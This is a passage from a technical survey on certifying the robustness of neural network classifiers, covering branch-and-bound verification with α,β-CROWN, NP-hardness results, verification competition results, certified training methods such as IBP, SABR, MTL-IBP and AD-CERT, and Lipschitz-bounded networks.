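3. Otherwise, pick an uncertain neuron, split the case into "active" and "inactive", and go back to step 1 with each half.

Once a case has no uncertain neurons left, the network is linear there and a standard solver can find the exact minimum. Branch and bound is therefore complete for ReLU networks, as long as the solver accounts for the conditions of each case.

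The bound of 0.9 does not use such a condition. It comes from the corner $(0.7, 0.2)$, which this case excludes because $x_1$ is larger than $x_2$ there. β-CROWN corrects this by adding $\beta(x_1 - x_2)$ to the margin, for some $\beta \ge 0$. The added term is never positive in this case, so a lower bound on the new formula is also a lower bound on the margin. With $\beta = 1$ the formula becomes $2x_1$, and the bound rises to the exact value of 1.4. As with $\alpha$, any permitted value of $\beta$ gives a valid bound, and gradient ascent searches for a value that makes the bound tighter.

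A verifier can also split the input box. If it halves the range of $x_1$, plain IBP succeeds, giving 0.1 in each half. This works well for networks with few inputs. But halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image would give $2^{3072}$ boxes, so verifiers for image classifiers usually split on neurons instead.

The table compares the methods on the small network. The third column gives the radius below which each method can certify the input $(1, 0.5)$.

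| Method | Bound at radius 0.3 | Certifies radii below | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.25 | about two runs of the network |
| IBP, $x_1$ cut in half | 0.1 | 0.33 | twice as much |
| CROWN | 0.35 | 0.42 | a backward calculation for every neuron |
| CROWN with neuron splits | 0.4 | 0.5 (exact) | up to $2^k$ cases for $k$ uncertain neurons |

For a fully connected network with $L$ layers of $n$ neurons, running the network once takes about $Ln^2$ multiplications, and CROWN takes about $L^2n^3/2$. With seven layers of 250 neurons, CROWN takes nearly 900 times as many multiplications as running the network once.

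### α,β-CROWN

The leading complete verifier, α,β-CROWN, combines these methods. It also adds cutting planes, which are inequalities that link several neurons and rule out combinations of values the network can't produce. For small networks, it can pass the problem to a general-purpose solver, with one yes-or-no variable for each uncertain neuron.

Much of alpha-beta-CROWN's advantage comes from running on graphics cards. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that it can process tens of thousands of cases at once. It also accepts many functions other than ReLU networks, including transformers and the equations of a physical system. An engineer can therefore use it to check that a neural controller brings a drone back to a stable position from anywhere in a region.

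### Why exact verification is hard

Finding the exact minimum margin is NP-hard, so no speedup can let a verifier always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. Katz and colleagues gave the original proof in 2017. Sälzer and Lange repaired gaps in it in 2021 and showed that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

The reason is that a small ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a logic puzzle in which each variable must be set to true or false so that every clause in a list holds. If 1 means true and 0 means false, the clause "a or b or not c" fails only when c is 1 and a and b are 0. The neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ outputs 1 in that case and 0 otherwise. Two more neurons per variable can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. An input that keeps all these checks at zero solves the puzzle, so a verifier that decides whether such an input exists also decides whether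 the puzzle has a solution.

Not every instance of an NP-hard problem is difficult. One verifier benchmark consists of 100 puzzles encoded in this way, with up to 100 variables each, and α,β-CROWN solved them all. But Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) observe in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that hard properties of trained networks often remain unsolved within any reasonable amount of computation.

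### What intervals can express

IBP failed on the small network, but another network that computes the same function might have tighter interval bounds. The obvious network for $|x|$, for example, is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. For inputs from −1 to 1, IBP gives it an output range of 0 to 2, twice as wide as the true range of 0 to 1.

A larger network does much better. It cuts the output into $N$ thin layers and adds them up:

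$$|x| = \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \min\!\left(\tfrac{1}{N},\; \mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{k}{N}) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x - \tfrac{k}{N})\right).$$

IBP may still count the same increase twice within a layer, but no layer can contribute more than $1/N$. With ten layers and 30 neurons, IBP gives the correct range of 0 to 1. Its error is less than 0.1 for any other interval between −1 and 1.

Baader, Mirman and Vechev proved in 2020 that for every continuous function on a closed and bounded region and any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose interval bounds are within $\delta$ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box in the region. Loose intervals are therefore a property of particular networks, and robust classifiers with tight intervals exist.

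The theorem doesn't provide a practical way to find these networks. Its construction lays a grid over the input region, so the number of neurons grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions. In 2022, Wang and colleagues extended the result to most common activation functions. They also proved that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient general method can construct such networks.

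In 2021, Mirman, Baader and Vechev proved that for any network that classifies just three points, there is a valid robustness claim about those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Despite appearances, this is compatible with the 2020 theorem, in which the network is built to meet a tolerance chosen in advance, because here the claim is chosen after the network is fixed. The layered network for $|x|$ shows how both can hold. However large $N$ is, IBP slightly overestimates the maximum on some intervals, such as those that end halfway through a layer on both sides of zero.

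The 2021 paper's stronger result applies only to networks with one hidden layer. For any radius below 1, there is a set of points that no such network can classify with an interval proof of robustness at that radius, even though the points are at least 2 apart and their balls don't overlap. An interval proof for such a set therefore requires more than one hidden layer.

A 2024 paper by Baader and three co-authors shows that even the tightest linear relaxation that treats neurons one at a time is inexact for every ReLU network that computes the larger of two numbers. Splitting avoids this limit but takes exponential time in the worst case.

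None of these theorems determines how much accuracy a trainable network must lose for its intervals to be tight. Images from different classes are usually much further apart than the certified radius, so a classifier doesn't need exact bounds everywhere.

### Results from the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for verifiers, is the best public test of what complete methods can verify. Each instance has a network, a property to prove and a time limit. The verifier must return a proof or a counterexample, and all teams use cloud machines that cost the same. α,β-CROWN won for the fourth year in a row in 2024 (Wyllie, 2024, *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification*), and won again in 2025 and 2026.

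*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that α,β-CROWN solved 2,575 of 2,699 instances (95.4%) in the main track in 2025. In 2026 it solved 3,164 of 3,373 (93.8%), proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The 2026 track had 24 sets of problems instead of 16, including some especially hard ones, so the lower share doesn't mean that the verifier got worse.

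These totals overstate the field's progress, because almost a third of the 2026 instances involve sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters. α,β-CROWN solved all of these and 91% of the rest. The table shows its results on selected problem sets, with instance counts from 2026.

| Problem set | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved in 2025 | Solved in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
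| Drone controller stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 100% |
| Sentence classification | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62.5% | 61.5% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| Residual network, Tiny ImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 87.5% | 88.5% |
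| VGG16, ImageNet | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% | 100% |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and in 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these let the attacker change only one pixel, which leaves most neurons firmly active or inactive. Others allow changes to every pixel, but Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of those changes, so the result is little evidence that VGG16 is robust at the usual radii. The vision transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters, but α,β-CROWN failed on more than a third of their instances at a radius of only 1/255. Besides ReLUs, transformers contain operations such as softmax that are harder to bound with straight lines.

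The shares in the table are not certified accuracies, because whoever proposes a problem set also chooses its instances and may leave out the easy ones. For example, the α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer sets and left out images that a basic CROWN-style calculation can certify.

Two simple entrants suggest how much splitting helps. SuperSimple runs an attack, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It solved 46% of the 2026 instances but found 544 proofs, about a quarter as many as α,β-CROWN, though running without a graphics card may explain part of that gap. On aircraft collision avoidance, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold. Agate, an unfinished tool that splits the input box and bounds each piece with plain IBP, proved 85. These networks have only five inputs, and many splits more than made up for IBP's looser bounds.

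The runner-up in 2026 was Vibecheck, which solved 3,108 instances with no wrong answers. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak created it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, mostly using the Opus 4.8 model.

### When the verifier runs out of time

CNN7 networks trained for certification are still difficult to verify completely. Konstantin Kaulen trained six of them, three of standard width and three wider, and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The verifier ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 instances, and those timeouts alone took about 35 days of computing.

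At a radius of 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the standard network had a certified accuracy of 66.0% and the wider one 60.3%. The verifier timed out on 6.6% of images for the standard network and 14.3% for the wider one, so their true robust accuracy could be as high as 72.6% and 74.6%, respectively. The wider network may well be more robust, but its certified accuracy is lower because it is harder to verify.

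For the 2026 competition, Kaulen chose 60 of these instances, including 18 on which α,β-CROWN had run out of time. It solved 38 of the 60, more than any other entrant.

### Proofs that turn out to be wrong

Competition results also show how hard it is to check a verifier. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, compared with 100 for α,β-CROWN. But α,β-CROWN also reported counterexamples for 29 instances, so at least 19 of NNV's proofs conflicted with these counterexamples. Under the organizers' strict check, none of these conflicts counted against NNV, and it came first on this problem set. When the check allowed for rounding differences of up to one millionth between machines, 19 of NNV's proofs counted as wrong and its score on the set was negative.

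In 2026, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 instances in a vision transformer problem set, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. The α,β-CROWN team built this set and removed most images with known counterexamples, so it is a weak test of whether the proofs are correct. ACT also received ten penalties for wrong or unsupported answers on other problem sets, which is a reason for caution about its 200 reported proofs.

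SoundnessBench was built to expose such errors. Its designers planted counterexamples in some of its networks that standard attacks tend to miss. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty of the 2026 main track there, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received eight. In the longer term, the organizers want verifiers to output each proof in a form that a separate program can check.

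## Training networks so that interval bounds are tight

Adversarial training makes a network hard to attack but usually no easier to verify. Melis and colleagues demonstrate this with pairs of CNN7 networks. The teacher in each pair had ordinary adversarial training, and the student learned partly from the teacher and partly from interval bounds, using their AD-CERT method. The table shows their accuracies in percent, with the teacher's before the arrow and the student's after it.

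| Data set and ℓ∞ radius | Clean | Attack-tested | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.43 → 98.85 | 93.83 → 94.64 | about 0 → 93.98 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67 → 79.21 | 72.41 → 68.39 | about 0 → 65.08 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55 → 53.69 | 41.99 → 36.69 | about 0 → 35.84 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78 → 40.06 | 33.16 → 31.14 | about 0 → 28.19 |

As in CTBENCH, each zero comes from only ten test images, none of which the verifier could certify in time. If a fifth of all images were certifiable, a sample of ten would still include none of them about one time in nine. But the result was the same for every teacher, and the students' certified accuracies are far too high for chance to explain the difference.

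The students pay for their certificates mainly in clean accuracy, which falls by almost 20 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

Certified training helps by leaving the verifier fewer uncertain neurons to split on. In CTBENCH, Mao and colleagues estimated that an IBP-trained network for MNIST at a radius of 0.1 had about a third as many uncertain neurons as one trained with EDAC, a strong form of adversarial training. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, they estimated that only about 1% of the IBP-trained network's neurons were uncertain.

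### Training on a bound

Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss. If $m_i$ is the true class's score minus the score of class $i$, the loss is

$$L(m) = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \neq y} e^{-m_i}\Big),$$

which falls as the margins grow. Robust training tries to minimize the highest loss anywhere in the ball, $L_{\text{worst}}$. Computing this exactly for every training image would take far too long.

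Adversarial training replaces it with $L_{\text{PGD}}$, the loss at the worst input that a PGD attack finds. IBP training instead computes a lower bound $\underline{m}_i$ on each margin and uses $L_{\text{IBP}} = L(\underline{m})$. The true value lies between the two:

$$L_{\text{PGD}} \le L_{\text{worst}} \le L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

If $L_{\text{IBP}}$ is below $\ln 2$ (about 0.69), every lower bound is positive and IBP certifies the image. Training to reduce this loss can therefore produce certificates directly.

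This doesn't work if training starts at the full radius, because the intervals in an untrained deep network widen at every layer until the bounds are useless. Gowal and colleagues therefore started with a radius of zero and increased it over hundreds of epochs, or passes through the training images. They also mixed in the clean loss,

$$\kappa L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa) L_{\text{IBP}},$$

and lowered $\kappa$ as the radius grew. In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this process. They chose initial weights that keep the intervals from growing, added a penalty for intervals that widen anyway, and put a normalization step before each ReLU. A typical schedule for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 now increases the radius over 80 epochs and trains for 160 in total.

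CROWN-IBP, from 2020, uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and the tighter CROWN calculation only for the final margins. Its loss is

$$\beta L_{\text{CROWN-IBP}} + (1-\beta) L_{\text{IBP}},$$

where $\beta$ starts at 1 and falls while the radius grows. The tighter bounds steady the early part of training, and IBP then takes over.

### Mixing attacks with intervals

$L_{\text{IBP}}$ can be much higher than the true worst-case loss, so minimizing it lowers the network's accuracy more than necessary. The most successful recent methods use a loss between $L_{\text{PGD}}$ and $L_{\text{IBP}}$.

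SABR, which Müller and three co-authors published in 2023, runs IBP on a small part of the ball. It first uses PGD to find an adversarial example. Then it places a box of radius $\lambda\epsilon$ around that point, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, and moves the box if necessary so that it fits inside the ball. The loss is

$$L_{\text{SABR}} = L\big(\underline{m} \text{ over the small box}\big).$$

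TAPS, from the same year, splits the network instead. It passes intervals through the early layers and runs an attack through the rest. The intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack underestimates it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS does the same but starts from SABR's small box.

MTL-IBP, which De Palma and five co-authors proposed in 2024, is a weighted sum:

$$L_{\text{MTL-IBP}} = (1-\alpha) L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

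The same team's CC-IBP mixes the margins before computing the loss, and Exp-IBP multiplies powers of the two losses, $L_{\text{PGD}}^{1-\alpha} L_{\text{IBP}}^{\alpha}$.

The table compares these losses on the small network from the previous section, at the input $(1, 0.5)$ with a radius of 0.3. The SABR row uses a box of radius 0.1 centred on $(1, 0.3)$.

| Loss | Margin it uses | Value |
|---|---|---|
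| Clean | 1 | 0.313 |
| PGD, if the attack finds the worst input | 0.4 | 0.513 |
| CROWN-IBP | 0.35 | 0.533 |
| SABR | 0.2 | 0.598 |
| MTL-IBP with α = 0.5 | 0.4 and −0.2 | 0.656 |
| IBP | −0.2 | 0.798 |

SABR, TAPS and MTL-IBP are called unsound because their losses can be lower than the true worst-case loss. Certificates for the trained networks are still valid, because the loss is only used to choose the weights and a sound verifier then checks the network over the whole perturbation ball. A poor loss can still reduce the number of inputs that are certified.

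### Learning from a robust teacher

The two newest methods also use an adversarially trained teacher. CC-DIST, which De Palma published in 2026, treats the last part of the network as a classifier and everything before it as a feature extractor that turns an image into $k$ numbers. It trains the student's features to stay close to the teacher's:

$$L_{\text{CC-DIST}} = L_{\text{CC-IBP}} + \beta \sum_{i=1}^{k} \max\left\{(\overline{h}_i - t_i)^2,\; (\underline{h}_i - t_i)^2\right\}.$$

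Here $t_i$ is the teacher's feature for the clean image. CC-DIST computes $\overline{h}_i$ and $\underline{h}_i$ by adding the student's feature for an adversarial example, with weight $1-\alpha$, to the upper and lower interval bounds, respectively, with weight $\alpha$. The constant $\beta$ controls the teacher's influence.

AD-CERT uses the teacher's class probabilities instead and keeps the intervals in a separate term:

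$$L_{\text{AD-CERT}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{teacher}}(x)\,\|\,P_{\text{student}}(x_{\text{adv}})\big) + \alpha L_{\text{IBP}}.$$

The teacher sees the clean image and the student sees an adversarial version, so the student learns to respond to the altered image as the teacher responds to the original. When Melis and colleagues left out the IBP term and showed the student only clean images, the student's accuracy under attack at 2/255 was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. With adversarial images, the student's accuracy was 73.62%.

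The probabilities also give the student a finite target. If the teacher assigns 70% to "cat" and 20% to "dog", the student matches it when the margin between those classes is $\ln(0.7/0.2)$, or about 1.25. The usual adversarial loss keeps decreasing however large the margin grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes the loss easier to minimize together with the IBP term, but their experiments do not isolate this effect. Replacing the robust teacher with one trained on clean images lowered certified accuracy at 8/255 by only about half a percentage point.

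### Why looser bounds train better networks

Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with the tightest bounds available makes the results worse, though it seems the natural choice. They trained the same MNIST network with several kinds of bound and measured certified accuracy at a radius of 0.3. The tightness score in the table reflects how many images each method certifies on an ordinary network across a range of radii.

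| Bounds used in training | Tightness score | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, without the switch to IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP on every network, so any image that IBP certifies, hBox certifies too. The best network for hBox must therefore have at least as high a certified accuracy as the best network for IBP. Training simply fails to find it.

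Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss. One is discontinuity, which a single neuron can illustrate. Suppose the neuron's input $z$ ranges from −1 to $u$. CROWN bounds the ReLU from below with the line 0 if $u$ is at most 1, and with the line $z$ if $u$ is greater. The lower bound on the neuron's output is therefore 0 when $u$ is 0.99 and −1 when $u$ is 1.01. Training adjusts weights by following the slope of the loss, which does not reflect this jump.

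The other property is sensitivity, meaning that a small change in the weights can alter the loss in a complicated way. DeepZ is continuous but sensitive, because it approximates each uncertain ReLU with lines of slope $u/(u-l)$. These slopes depend on the weights of all earlier layers and multiply from one layer to the next. IBP is also continuous and is much less sensitive.

This explanation fits the ranking, but comparing a few methods can't show that these properties cause it. Jovanović and colleagues tried to repair the tighter methods and found that improving one property often made another worse, so they could not isolate either cause.

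*Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) provides a more direct test, because it keeps the tight bounds and changes only the loss. It replaces the loss at the weights $\theta$ with an average over slightly altered weights:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\delta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\big[L(\theta+\delta)\big].$$

The average turns a sudden jump into a slope that training can follow. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, adds noise to the image. One version, PGPE, estimates the slope from loss values alone, so it works even with bounds that have no usable gradient. The other, RGS, uses gradients and needs much less computation. With tight bounds, these methods beat the best existing methods on the same architecture in many settings. This is good evidence that tight bounds fail in training because the loss is hard to minimize. It has not changed common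 practice, however, and in 2025 CTBENCH still described plain intervals as the most effective choice for training.

### What interval training does to the weights

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, looked at what IBP does to the network. They define propagation tightness as the width of the exact output range divided by the width of the IBP range. For a network with two linear layers $W_1$ and $W_2$ and no ReLUs, the ratio for each output is

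$$\tau = \frac{|W_2 W_1|\,\epsilon}{|W_2|\,|W_1|\,\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a list of the input radii. The exact calculation multiplies the weights before removing their signs, so opposite effects can cancel. IBP removes the signs first.

When both neurons in the small network are active, the margin's exact range has a radius of $2\epsilon$ and its IBP range has a radius of $4\epsilon$, so the tightness is 0.5.

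IBP is exact only if each input affects a given output in the same direction through every neuron that connects them, and $x_1$ does not do this in that network. This condition is so restrictive that if the combined matrix is 10-by-10 and no weights are zero, only 19 of its 100 signs can be chosen freely. The restriction helps explain why IBP-trained networks lose so much clean accuracy.

The tightness of interval bounds in an untrained linear network falls exponentially with depth. Training with interval bound propagation (IBP) makes the bounds tighter, and in ReLU networks they become almost exact. Training methods that don't use IBP barely change the tightness. SABR and similar methods tighten the bounds less than pure IBP does, but they certify more images.

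Tight intervals are therefore useful only as a way to raise certified accuracy. In CTBENCH, the networks with the highest certified accuracy at small radii had a tightness close to zero, and certified accuracy fell steadily as tightness rose. At large radii, all the networks were much tighter and there was no clear pattern. Researchers accordingly give the IBP term less weight at small radii. For MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10, CTBENCH tried values of the weight $\alpha$ from 0.01 to 0.05 at 2/255, and from 0.4 to 0.6 at 8/255. A little interval training is enough at small radii because branch and bound can close the remaining gap after training.

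### Accuracy on the standard benchmarks

The table gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy, in percent. The "retuned" rows come from CTBENCH, and the last three rows come from the comparison by Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a specialized network whose outputs can't change faster than its inputs. All the other networks are CNN7s, which have more than ten million parameters.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 |
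|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, as published in 2021 | 66.84 / 52.85 | 48.94 / 34.97 | 25.92 / 17.87 |
| IBP, retuned | 67.49 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 26.77 / 19.82 |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 67.60 / 57.11 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 28.44 / 22.14 |
| SABR, retuned | 77.86 / 63.61 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 30.58 / 20.96 |
| TAPS or STAPS, retuned | 77.05 / 64.21 | 49.96 / 35.25 | 30.63 / 22.31 |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 78.82 / 64.41 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 35.97 / 27.73 |
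| CC-DIST | 81.55 / 64.60 | 55.13 / 35.52 | 43.78 / 27.88 |
| AD-CERT | 79.21 / 65.08 | 53.69 / 35.84 | 40.06 / 28.19 |
| SortNet | 67.72 / 56.94 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 25.69 / 18.18 |

Certified accuracy has improved substantially at small radii, but on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, five years of work on CNN7 raised it only from 34.97% to 35.84%. SortNet reaches 40.39% at that radius but does badly at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet.

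The lack of progress at 8/255 may be because the networks use too few of their neurons. In CTBENCH, every certified training method left CIFAR-10 networks with few active neurons at the large radius, while adversarially trained networks had more. The methods also tend to fail on the same images. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, none of six certified networks could be proved robust on 452 of the 10,000 test images. There would be almost no such images if the networks failed independently. Because their failures overlap, combining several networks would help little.

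Interval training can also improve resistance to attacks when no proof is needed. De Palma, Durand and colleagues (2024), in *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness*, studied adversarial training with a one-step attack, which is much faster than using PGD. However, the network may suddenly learn to resist only the one-step attack and lose nearly all its resistance to PGD. Exp-IBP prevented this failure. With shallower networks and longer training, pure IBP beat adversarial training with ten-step PGD at large radii on CIFAR-10. These are special settings, though. In CTBENCH, the best attack-tested accuracy of a certified network at 8/255 was 36.11%, slightly above the 35.93% from PGD training but well below the 42.48% from EDAC.

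### Old methods with better settings

Much of the apparent progress came from comparing well-tuned new methods with badly tuned old ones. Researchers often copied earlier results from the original papers, even when those papers used weaker verifiers or less computing time. CTBENCH put the methods into one code library and tuned each one.

They also found faults in how published code handled batch normalization, which rescales a neuron's values using their average and spread over a batch of images. Some programs split a batch to save memory and then computed separate statistics for each part. Others changed the statistics between the attack and the loss calculation, so different terms of the loss effectively came from different networks.

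For IBP on MNIST at a radius of 0.3, the published settings gave 93.18% certified accuracy in the new library, close to the original 93.10%. Tuning the settings then raised it to 93.80%, a larger change than switching libraries had made. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, retuned MTL-IBP beat retuned IBP by 0.13 percentage points, or 13 test images.

Kaulen and colleagues argue that even this comparison is unfair, because it shows each method as a single point on a trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. They instead search for each method's Pareto front, the set of networks for which neither accuracy can rise without the other falling. They trained up to 300 networks for each method and benchmark, using a search program to choose the settings. They scored the networks during the search with fast incomplete verifiers, then verified a selection of the best with α,β-CROWN.

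Their results on Tiny ImageNet show how much the settings matter. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

| Method | Original paper | CTBENCH | Kaulen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 40.61 / 28.86 |
| MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

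Certified accuracy rose by 12.8 percentage points from IBP in 2021 to the best MTL-IBP network in 2026. Better settings for IBP account for 3.7 of those points, and the other 9.1 are MTL-IBP's lead over IBP when both are equally tuned. The new losses therefore help, but tuning can matter as much as the choice of loss, since SABR gained 8.4 points from tuning alone.

Tuning also changes how AD-CERT ranks against other methods. Melis and colleagues report its 28.19% on Tiny ImageNet as a new record, but they do not compare it with the results that Kaulen and colleagues published the same year. In those results, MTL-IBP reaches 30.67%, and retuned SABR beats AD-CERT in both clean and certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT's 65.08% is higher than either method's best result in that study, but lower than the 66.0% of the CNN7 that Kaulen trained for the verification competition.

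The direct comparison between AD-CERT and CC-DIST has a similar problem. When Melis and colleagues trained CC-DIST themselves, using settings chosen for AD-CERT, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, compared with the published 64.60%. They acknowledge that more tuning could reduce the gap.

### Choosing a point on the trade-off

A Pareto front shows how much clean accuracy a user gives up for each gain in certified accuracy. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, one MTL-IBP network has 79.87% clean and 64.54% certified accuracy, while a SABR network has 81.96% and 64.11%. Most users would probably give up 0.4 points of certified accuracy for two more points of clean accuracy, but a ranking by certified accuracy alone puts the MTL-IBP network first. SABR is also the better choice for high clean accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy.

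At 8/255, all four methods, including plain IBP, contribute to the combined front. Older methods gained a lot from settings that later researchers had dropped, especially the gradual shift from clean loss to interval loss. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP's clean accuracy rose from 71.52% to 76.78%, and its certified accuracy rose from 53.97% to 59.86%.

The fronts may still miss good networks. The quick verifiers' ranking usually agreed well with the final one, but the correlation was only 0.33 for MTL-IBP at 2/255. The search also trained each network only once, so chance affected the results. When Kaulen and colleagues repeated the training with different random seeds, the standard deviation was as high as half a percentage point, which is larger than many of the gaps between published methods.

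A more serious problem is that researchers commonly choose their settings using the same test images on which they report accuracy, which favours settings that suit those particular images. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable, but then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. Every front at 2/255, and almost every front at 8/255, was worse than the corresponding one from the original search. Having fewer images to train on may explain part of the difference. Even so, the published accuracies are probably somewhat higher than the networks would achieve on new images from the same source.

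### The hours after training

Certified training makes verification feasible, but it is still slow. AD-CERT at 2/255 took about 7 hours to train on part of one A100, a data-centre graphics card, and about 73 hours to certify. At 8/255, certification took only 10 hours, because simple bounds are enough to decide most images.

Comparing whole fronts requires verifying many networks. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, Kaulen and colleagues spent 1,311 hours verifying ten MTL-IBP networks at 2/255 and 1,585 hours on eleven SABR networks. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut these times to 208 and 227 hours and left the fronts almost unchanged. They recommend designing training methods that make networks quick to verify, rather than giving verifiers ever more time to certify a few extra images.

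## Lipschitz-bounded networks and the size of model each method reaches

Verifying those CNN7 networks took hundreds of hours because the verifier had to search for a separate proof for each image. A Lipschitz-bounded network needs no search because its design limits how fast its scores can change, so the scores for an image determine a certified radius. The largest network certified by a deterministic method uses this third kind of certificate and has about two billion parameters.

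### A certificate from one run of the network

Let $F$ be the list of class scores, and suppose $F$ has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the ℓ2 norm. If an attacker adds $\delta$ to the image, the scores change by some vector $\Delta$ no longer than $\delta$. The top class $y$ then gains or loses $\Delta_y - \Delta_i$ on a rival class $i$, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality

$$|\Delta_y - \Delta_i| \le \sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{\Delta_y^2 + \Delta_i^2} \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\delta\|_2.$$

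The worst case lowers the top score and raises the rival's by the same amount. If the top class leads the runner-up by a margin $m$, the answer therefore stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R = \frac{m}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

For a network with Lipschitz constant $L$, the certified radius is $m/(L\sqrt{2})$, where $m$ is the gap between the two highest class scores. If $L = 1$ and the two highest scores are 5.0 for "cat" and 3.2 for "dog", the gap is 1.8 and the certified radius is 1.27.

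Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of the layers gives a bound for the whole network. The constant of ReLU is 1, and that of a weight matrix is its spectral norm, the most it can stretch any vector. In the small network from the section on interval bounds, the matrix with rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ stretches every vector by exactly $\sqrt{2}$. The margin at $(1, 0.5)$ is 1, so the certified radius is $1/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}) = 0.5$. This radius is exact, because the margin reaches zero at $(1, 0)$, which is 0.5 away.

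The bound is exact here because the matrix stretches all directions equally. In an ordinary network, each matrix stretches some directions more than others, and the direction one layer stretches most is rarely the one the next layer stretches most, so the product of the constants is far too high and the certificate is close to useless. A large margin doesn't help either. *Lipschitz Thinking* shows an ordinary ResNet-56 whose margin of 10.2 on a CIFAR-10 image falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a Lipschitz-bounded network certifies a radius of 0.24.

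### Layers that don't stretch

Designers avoid this problem with orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. Every layer then has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, and the bound for the whole network is also 1. However, it is difficult to keep the matrices orthogonal while training changes them.

One way to make the weight matrices orthogonal is to add the penalty $\frac{\beta}{2}\|W^T W - I\|_F^2$ to the training loss. This pulls each matrix $W$ towards orthogonality but doesn't guarantee it. Another approach computes the weights from unconstrained parameters $\theta$ with a formula that always gives an orthogonal matrix, such as $\exp(\theta - \theta^T)$, but the program must evaluate the formula for every layer at every training step. A third approach changes the optimizer so that every step keeps $W$ orthogonal.

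A network with small margins would still have tiny certificates, so the training loss must also increase the margins. GloRo does this by adding an artificial class whose score is the highest that any rival class could reach, relative to the top class, within the ball. The network certifies an image unless the added class scores highest.

### LiResNet and the first deterministic results on ImageNet

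Before 2023, the best Lipschitz-bounded networks were fairly shallow, and adding layers tended to make them worse. Residual blocks had helped ordinary networks become deep. They compute $x + g(x)$, which gives the signal a direct path past the layers in $g$. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, the usual bound for the block is $1 + K$, so twelve blocks with $K = 1$ give a bound of 4,096 for the network. A block reaches its bound only if $x$ and $g(x)$ point in the same direction, which is unlikely in a space with thousands of dimensions.

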